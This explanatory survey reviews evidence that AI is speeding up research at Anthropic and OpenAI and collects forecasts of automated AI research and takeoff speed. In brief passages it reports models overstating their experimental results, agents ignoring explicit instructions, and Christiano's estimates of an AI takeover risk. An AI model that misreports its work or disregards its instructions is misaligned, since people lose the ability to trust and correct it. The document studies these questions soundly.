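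Several factors make a single winner less likely. Leading companies use similar designs, buy from the same suppliers and hire from the same pool of researchers. A government can inspect a company or cut off its power supply. Hanson suggested that developers worried about losing could exchange shares, so that each would profit if another won. Chan and colleagues think the spread of new abilities could help preserve checks on power, and that better technology could make conflict less likely in areas where it favours defenders.

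Current evidence suggests a small leading group more than a single winner. Four US companies had public models within about two months of one another, and open models were a few months behind. But most of this evidence comes from a period when people still did much of the research and companies released many of their best models. If AI took over the research and the best models stayed private, ideas would spread more slowly, and even a two-month lead could become decisive.

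### Organisations that adopt late

Even if no leading company pulled ahead of the others, everyone outside the leading group could fall behind. Yudkowsky made this point to Hanson, saying it is much easier to argue that AIs won't outrun each other than that they won't outrun people. Hospitals, small firms and local governments that are slow to adopt AI could fall behind in a similar way.

Cyber defence is a clear example because attackers can choose the weakest target. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) studies "trailing-edge" organisations, which depend on old software, employ too few security staff and install updates slowly. The best-equipped companies may be able to use AI to remove most flaws from their software, but a small hospital probably cannot, even if it could buy the same AI.

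Many of these organisations have so far been partly protected because they were not worth attacking. Suppose a criminal expects to make $2,000 from a small firm, but the attack takes $10,000 worth of an expert's time. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the attack becomes profitable even though the firm's defences are no worse.

Attackers would also need less time to exploit a newly discovered flaw. A firm that installs updates within 20 days is safe from an attacker who needs 30 days, but exposed for 18 days to one who needs only two. Murphy and Stone therefore argue that slow organisations will have to fix flaws faster than today's best defenders do and use software that can better withstand attacks.

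The spread of open models makes it more urgent to fix vulnerable systems. If open models stay four months behind the leading companies' models, attackers can download the same abilities four months later and remove any built-in safeguards. A hospital that starts replacing a vulnerable system when the leading models gain those abilities, and needs a year to finish, would then be exposed for eight months. Leading developers could help by giving defenders early access, but the hospital would still need someone to install the fixes without interrupting patient care.

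## How much is AI already speeding up research inside AI companies?

AI companies use their newest models before anyone else, and for the kind of work those models do best, so an acceleration caused by AI should appear at these companies first. There is now good evidence that progress has sped up at Anthropic. It is harder to establish how much of the speed-up is due to AI, partly because outsiders cannot see most of the relevant data.

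### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

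Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the general score of AI ability. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The table shows the results, and how many months a year of progress at the current pace would have taken at the earlier pace.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before | Months of earlier progress in one year |
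|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, central estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 (18 to 34) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | 17 |

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It is also unsure how far the result applies to messier work. Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks.

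Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A third possibility is that Anthropic really has sped up more than its rivals, in which case its lead should grow. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

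Adding newer, unreleased models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also fit a pattern in which progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation harder to defend.

Anthropic's view was close to METR's, but the company described it differently in public. In August it announced that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers from the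 private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

A doubled pace is still far below the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' example of an intelligence explosion. It is also hard to tell from a one-year average whether Anthropic has moved to a new, steady pace or is at the start of a continuing acceleration.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

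Growth in an input can explain an acceleration only if the input has started to grow faster than before. If Anthropic had tripled its training compute every year since 2024, that growth would already be part of the earlier pace. METR had the company's compute data and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. As for staff, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that Anthropic's human workforce is growing at more or less its old rate. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.)

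The remaining explanations are that each researcher is getting more done or that something else changed, such as the supply of compute for experiments. METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this. It thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025.

METR cannot publish its reasons for crediting AI, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw all of it might disagree about the 80% figure.

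Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety research and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one of its team members had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

The best public challenge to the 80% figure comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but experimental compute is a separate input. Researchers who can write code faster have more ideas ready to test, which gives the company a strong reason to buy more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a simple model of software research:

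software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If AI made researchers four times as productive and experimental compute stayed the same, software progress would be 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. If the company also quadrupled its experimental compute, progress would be four times as fast overall. In this model, AI accounts for 55% of the acceleration and the extra compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the whole acceleration to AI and 36% to compute.

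The split of credit depends on how easily Anthropic could get more experimental compute. Chips for experiments have to come from suppliers or from other uses, such as training and serving customers, and each extra batch may cost more than the last. If compute was hard to get, the company would have added less of it, and AI's share would be higher.

METR and Tadepalli may also be answering somewhat different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it worth having, then AI would be the ultimate cause of both parts. The distinction matters for policy because a government could restrict experimental compute much more directly than it could restrict researchers' productivity. Tadepalli thinks the result favours regulating experimental compute.

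Some of the acceleration may come from the arrival of reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, rather than from AI making researchers more productive. Epoch AI found that two separate trends fitted recent progress best, one for older models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. METR's earlier period includes months before these models existed, so it may be a slow baseline for comparison.

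A larger training run could have a similar effect. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Claude Mythos Preview jump, considers leaked information that the model belonged to a new, larger class. If it did, part of the jump could be temporary. Anthropic credited the jump to human research. METR's later data weaken the larger-run explanation, because the faster pace continued after April and training compute did not start growing faster over the period as a whole.

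### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) relies largely on data about how much code the company's engineers produce. Output per engineer was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

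Tom's Hardware also cited the same report as saying that Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But the time this saves depends on how much of the company's computation runs through that kind of code, and on whether people had already found the same improvements in the code it uses.

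Anthropic measured research more directly in September 2026 and found that the share of research work AI did autonomously had risen from 1% to 26% in five months. If AI took over tasks that used to fill 26% of researchers' time and did them instantly, researchers would get through their work only about 1.35 times as fast. The effect on progress would also depend on which tasks AI took over. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

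OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how much the company's researchers use AI, counting everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Until June, AI agents ran for fewer total hours than these people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

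These are measures of input, and an agent can run for three days without achieving anything. OpenAI therefore had an AI system judge whether its agents succeeded at tasks whose outcome was clear. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. However, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

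OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that by October the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day, about four times as much as in mid-August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, twice the 23% in March. The comparison may understate the improvement, because researchers tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents.

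The same OpenAI data show that progress is uneven within a single company. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at one didn't affect the chance of success at the other, agents would complete both without help only about 20% of the time.

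OpenAI also sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which covers the research process from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of their output. Researchers also asked each other for help less often. Several teams had held regular sessions where colleagues could bring broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions to work on other system improvements.

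Researchers at OpenAI ran more experiments each in August than in any month since records began in January 2025. The company's compute had also grown significantly, so better agents were probably not the only cause. Researchers seem to value that compute highly. In the same month, new security rules restricted work on Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and the number of chips allocated to one kind of Astra training and experiment fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved work on other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

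### What researchers think they gain

Employees' own estimates are much higher than METR's figure for progress. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median answer in Anthropic's staff surveys was a twofold gain with Claude Opus 4.6 and a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff that the internal models now make them about 12 times as productive.

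It is unclear what such numbers mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written by Ryan Greenblatt in April, explains that, read strictly, the fourfold figure means AI is as useful as letting every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster without any AI. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely and guessed that the true figure was about 1.55.

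Estimates of how much AI helps depend on whether the question is about speed or value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Someone who uses AI to produce three charts in the time one used to take has tripled their speed, even if the second and third charts are barely worth having. METR was also sceptical that the gains were as large as respondents reported. In an earlier METR study, programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so self-reports should be checked against another measure.

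### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends 16 hours on a project, eight writing code and eight on everything else, such as choosing the question and interpreting the results. If coding becomes eight times faster, it takes one hour and the project takes nine, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

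This example cannot fully explain Anthropic's figures, though. A researcher who finishes projects 1.8 times as fast, and needs the same amount of code for each, produces only 1.8 times as much code, but Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much. Either the rest of their work also sped up, or they now use much more code per project, for instance to test ideas they would once have dropped.

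Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses this observation to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff get done (Kwa 2026). The estimate depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how well extra code can make up for less of the other work. The table shows how much faster coding must have become to explain eight times as much code, and how much total research output would then have grown. It assumes that coding used to take half of all working time and that people divide their time as productively as possible.

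| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding must be faster by | Research output grows by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 2.9 times |

The last column hardly changes, which fits Kwa's conclusion that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. But the calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. If only half of the new code is useful, so that useful code has grown fourfold, the middle row's gain falls from 2.8 to 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. One reader of Kwa's note offered a reason for doubt from product development, where faster coding lets people test more ideas but they find good ones about as often as before.

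AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor than research output, because it also depends on compute. In the model Tadepalli uses, if research labour becomes 2.8 times as productive and experimental compute stays on its old path, software progress becomes about 1.8 times as fast. The rest of AI progress comes from larger training runs. If software used to provide between half and two-thirds of the total, overall progress becomes 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

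Cotra works through the same steps in reverse, starting from METR's finding that the pace of progress has doubled. If training compute grows no faster than before, software progress must have become two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter about equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the productivity boost has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the boost needed today at around tenfold.

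| | Starting from eight times as much code | Starting from doubled progress (Cotra) |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 2.8 times | 4 to 9 times at first, about 10 now |
| Software progress | 1.8 times | 2 to 3 times |
| Overall progress | 1.4 to 1.5 times | 2 times |

The two columns differ widely. Timing explains part of the gap, since the code figure is from the second quarter and METR's assessment ran until the end of October, by which time Anthropic had better models. AI also helps with tasks other than coding. Both calculations also keep experimental compute on its old path, which Tadepalli disputes. If Anthropic had increased experimental compute 2.8-fold as well, software progress would have become 2.8 times as fast and overall progress 1.9 to 2.2 times as fast. That would match METR's estimate without a tenfold boost to labour. The inputs are rough, so the match could be a coincidence,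 but it makes Tadepalli's explanation more plausible.

Cotra points out that a tenfold boost would be as though each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside, which is different from giving each of them a team of ten. Anthropic probably could not have achieved that by hiring any number of people. The staff's informal estimate of 12 is surprisingly close to tenfold, but it is weak evidence of such a boost because employees who say "12 times" may be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most.

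### Research that AI still does badly

AI does much less well on tests that give it a whole research problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable achieved 2%, and both overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results reveal little about their ability to invent one.

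Yet Claude Fable 5 was clearly useful to the people in METR's pilot study, who could steer it away from dead ends. A model can therefore be very useful as an assistant even if it is poor at invention.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), used a different kind of test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute for each. The agents could not have learned the answers in training because the answers had not been published. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

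*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring, how often to get feedback from AI review tools and how long the paper could be. A lack of scientific imagination does not explain these failures, and better training might fix them fairly soon. Two papers are also a very small sample, and authors may judge an answer harshly if it takes a different approach from their own.

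In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark published in February, an agent in one run beat the solution from a paper that a leading machine-learning conference had highlighted the year before, but the agents could not do this reliably. Unreliable agents may still be valuable to a company that can run many attempts, as long as it can recognise the good ones without much effort. On open-ended questions, recognising them usually takes an expert's time.

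### Which findings conflict?

The failures at open-ended research are compatible with a doubled pace of progress, because people at Anthropic and OpenAI still choose the questions and judge the results while AI writes code and runs experiments. Kirgis and colleagues likewise found that agents could do the engineering but not the research. These tests do contradict the idea that AI could already keep up the current pace without people.

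The dispute about staff productivity is harder to explain. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 in April and Cotra's figure of about 10 in November both refer to how much AI speeds up researchers across all their work. Better models may explain some of the difference, but a more than sixfold rise in about seven months would be extraordinary, so at least one of the estimates is probably far off. Greenblatt had expected AI progress this year to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before, so METR's result is some evidence that the lower guess was too low.

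Naam asked the sceptics' question in the title of a September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* Part of the answer may be that outsiders mostly see public models, while METR's estimate relies partly on unreleased ones. Naam raises a harder problem elsewhere, arguing from OpenAI's internal data that benchmark scores are rising faster than AI's usefulness in ordinary work. If that is right, METR's main estimate could overstate how much has changed, because it comes from benchmarks.

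OpenAI's figures support both sides. Agents doubled their success rate on real research tasks in seven months, which is hard to dismiss as better test-taking. Yet in October they failed at more than half of the two- to four-hour tasks researchers gave them, far more than METR's time horizons would suggest. METR's tasks are tidier, but a company's research depends on the kind of task OpenAI measured, so benchmark progress could double without the company's research as a whole speeding up as much.

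## How soon and how fast do forecasters expect the transition to be?

In November 2026, several forecasters brought forward their dates for the full automation of AI research because METR had found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Some now expect AI to take over the research within about a year. But when full automation happens is a separate question from how fast AI would improve afterwards.

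In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's report as evidence about both how soon the transition will come and how fast it will be, but stronger evidence about how soon. AI is already speeding up research more, and improving faster, than Davidson had expected, so full automation looks closer. It is harder to tell whether progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, and Davidson became only moderately more confident that it would.

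### How many years of progress could fit into one?

Davidson and Thomas Houlden had already studied the speed question in a 2025 simulation for Forethought. It begins on the day AI can do all of an AI company's research, so it does not forecast when that day will come. It has three main inputs, each drawn at random from a range:

- how much faster software progress becomes straight away: 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8
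- the returns to research effort, r: 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2
- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits: 6 to 16 factors of ten

Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They measured a year of progress by the recent combined pace of software and hardware.

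The initial speed-up strongly affects how much progress a year brings. Suppose software used to provide half of all AI progress, and hardware now stands still. If software improves eight times as fast as before, one year brings four years' worth of progress at the old rate. An initial speed-up of 2 would bring only one year's worth, and a speed-up of 32 would bring 16. These figures assume a constant pace, whereas in the simulation the pace rises or falls during the year depending on r.

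No company has automated all its research, so the initial speed-up is a guess. The limits are even less certain, because Davidson and Houlden based them on interviews about how far efficiency could exceed the human brain's. Davidson has agreed it is a fair criticism that the range for these limits should be much wider, which would make a really dramatic explosion more likely.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

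Since April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published forecasts of both the timing and the speed of the transition, using three main milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. A Superhuman AI Researcher meets the same test for the company's whole research staff. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

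The group's first scenario, *AI 2027*, went from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. For the forecast behind it, the group split the route into stages, estimated how long each would take people without AI, and divided that time by how much AI would be speeding up research at that point. A stage that would take people 20 years would take six months if AI made research 40 times as fast.

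In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this with a single model of both dates and speed. In the model, better AI writes more of the code and chooses better experiments, which speeds up software research and so improves AI again. It forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

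The dates have since moved earlier again. The table shows the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who usually expects the fastest progress of anyone in the group.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (median) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
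| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 |

The April change came mainly from METR's time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one. This was a judgement based on how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 seemed.

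In August, the AI Futures Project began basing its forecast mostly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, because nobody knows what time horizon full automation requires. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder around May 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be around November 2027.

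The August version also allowed for the time needed to retrain models, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. It still leaves out faster chip research and production, so Eli Lifland uses his judgement to shorten the model's takeoff times. Brendan Halstead shortens the longest ones for the same reason, but also gives a 25% chance that unknown delays will make the step from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI take at least six months.

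In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had implied a less than 4% chance of this by November. The group then tried several ways of forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
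| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last method gives a later date if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. All the group's forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, so they think it could easily follow within months.

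Most of these methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The February date is also calculated as if METR's estimate were exact, although METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If 80% of that speed-up were due to AI, AI alone would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.2, the figure the group uses for May. The true pace could therefore be much slower than the November forecast assumes.

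*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, an estimate later revised to about 75%. If the 65% pace continued, the whole takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, starting later and taking longer than in the scenario. Judging by AI-driven acceleration alone, however, Lifland and colleagues now think events are five months ahead of the scenario.

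### Individual forecasts in late 2026

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gave his own forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) and interviewed Paul Christiano for *Paul Christiano* (2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who is more sceptical. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives odds for one of the AI Futures Project's milestones.

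Two founders of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, have also given dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they mean different things by the term. The Free Press Journal reports Hassabis's view in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), and Digg reports Legg's in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
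| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the thinking tasks that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
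| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | About a third within a year, if development does not slow |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

Patel writes that earlier in 2026 he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind because of mathematics, where AI went from school competitions to a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, and AI still contributes little to the concepts. But AI companies mostly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. Patel therefore thinks that patiently trying and combining known ideas, which AI does well, is worth even more in AI research than in mathematics.

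The comparison is helpful but leaves out the effort needed to check a result, which can be much greater for a new training method than for a proof. Models also did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent such a method.

Cotra reaches a similar date with a simpler argument. If AI speeds up researchers more and more as it improves, and each gain makes the next one come faster, a naive extrapolation of the current pace leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that no bottleneck gets worse along the way.

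Christiano's forecast depends on the same loop. He expects automation to increase both the amount and the quality of AI research labour. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen.

His estimates of the risk of an AI takeover cover different periods and conditions. In a Toronto lecture, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that would slow them down.

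EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a higher figure, for three years in which AI companies fail to take proactive steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, but gives no period. Both forecasts are conditional. Dividing the 10% by the one-third chance of superintelligence would not show how dangerous Christiano thinks superintelligence is, because the one-third assumes that development does not slow, while the 10% allows for the possibility that it does.

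Erdil's scepticism is mostly about the software loop. He gives a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, better AI will use a fixed stock of chips and data so much more efficiently that roughly ten years of progress happens in six months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil gives superhuman AI before 2029 about the same chance as a software explosion, which suggests that he sees few other ways to get there so soon.

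### What groups of experts expected

Surveys are a useful comparison because individual forecasts attract attention when they are dramatic, though the best surveys predate METR's report. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) questioned 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in pace before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

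The median specialist gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. Supposing that AI had beaten people at day-long research tasks made little difference to the forecasts, since many of the forecasters already expected that by 2027.

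The two groups disagreed far more about the effects on the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. For every event, the median specialist gave a chance above 18% and the median superforecaster a chance below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they were asked to suppose that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. The specialists generally assumed that a tripled pace meant AGI, which they expected to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters doubted that even AGI would have that effect, because of physical barriers and human intervention.

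With only 18 participants, the exact medians mean little. The tripled pace would also be hard to reach. The two years would have to begin by the start of 2027, so one company's doubled pace in 2026 would not be enough unless progress accelerated further and spread across the whole frontier.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them described a similar path, from AI that helps with programming to AI that does research by itself. Most of the researchers at leading AI companies thought small improvements would be enough to get there. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as producing ideas that change the direction of a field.

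The company researchers have seen unreleased systems and rapid progress first-hand. One said colleagues had seen earlier arguments against fast progress proved false. But people who believe in fast progress are more likely to join these companies, whose investors reward ambitious claims. Academics face the opposite pressure. Peer review rewards criticism, and one participant feared that talking about an intelligence explosion would make a researcher look like a crackpot.

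The interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many hold each view. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some were recruited through personal recommendations. Field and colleagues also used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort the participants' positions into categories.

### What the forecasters disagree about

Much of the disagreement about speed is about the returns to research. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort improves AI. METR's report made him much more confident in the first link. If some of the recent progress came from easy gains in reinforcement learning instead, the third link is stronger than he thought.

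The middle link depends on bottlenecks, especially a shortage of compute for experiments. Davidson argues that the doubled pace rules out the strongest claims about these bottlenecks, because extra labour has already sped up progress a great deal, but he thinks compute could become a serious constraint later. His argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic's experimental compute grew along with its researchers' productivity, because the doubling would then not show what extra labour could do with a fixed number of chips.

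Forecasters also disagree about whether AI's skill at work that can be checked will carry over to judgement. Fifteen of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two said AI could already produce plenty of ideas, and the difficulty was recognising the good ones. People who think AI research mostly takes persistence tend to give earlier dates than those who think it needs rare insights.

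Different definitions explain some of the remaining gap. Erdil's chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 can be consistent with his median of 2040 for full automation, because a system could surpass experts at thinking long before robots could do every physical job. Similarly, Legg's minimal AGI could arrive years before AGI as Hassabis defines it. Hassabis has proposed a very demanding test, which is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

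Some forecasts also assume that nobody intervenes to slow development. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government delayed the milestones by years, that would not show that the group had misjudged the technology.

### Separate dates for separate fields

Few forecasters give different dates for different sectors. The AI Futures Project comes closest, with milestones that run from programming to AI research to all white-collar work. These milestones do not cover factories, laboratories or building sites, and the last one gives law, accounting and every other office job the same date. Patel similarly expects AI to master AI research first and to match the best experts in every other field soon afterwards.

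Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to control robots well enough to fold laundry and do other simple physical tasks at roughly human speed. His median for full automation is 2040, which suggests a gap of more than a decade between robots that can do simple chores and machines that can do all human work.

METR's pilot study compared sources of AI progress rather than industries. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate greatly, and that the improvements developers make after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up sharply. This matches the view that software will speed up before hardware, although the study gives no separate dates for the two.

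Forecasters have estimated how fast medicine could advance, but have given hardly any dates. Amodei guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. If it arrived in 2027, that period would end between 2032 and 2037, and if it arrived in 2040, between 2045 and 2050.

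## Which measurements would show how fast the transition is going?

METR's report on a single company shifted several forecasts by months. Regular measurements at every leading developer, and in the industries around them, would show much more clearly whether and where the transition is speeding up.

A good indicator has to change well before AI transforms the economy. It should be hard for a company to improve the figure without improving what it is meant to measure. It also has to distinguish acceleration caused by AI from the progress a company would get anyway by buying more chips or hiring more people.

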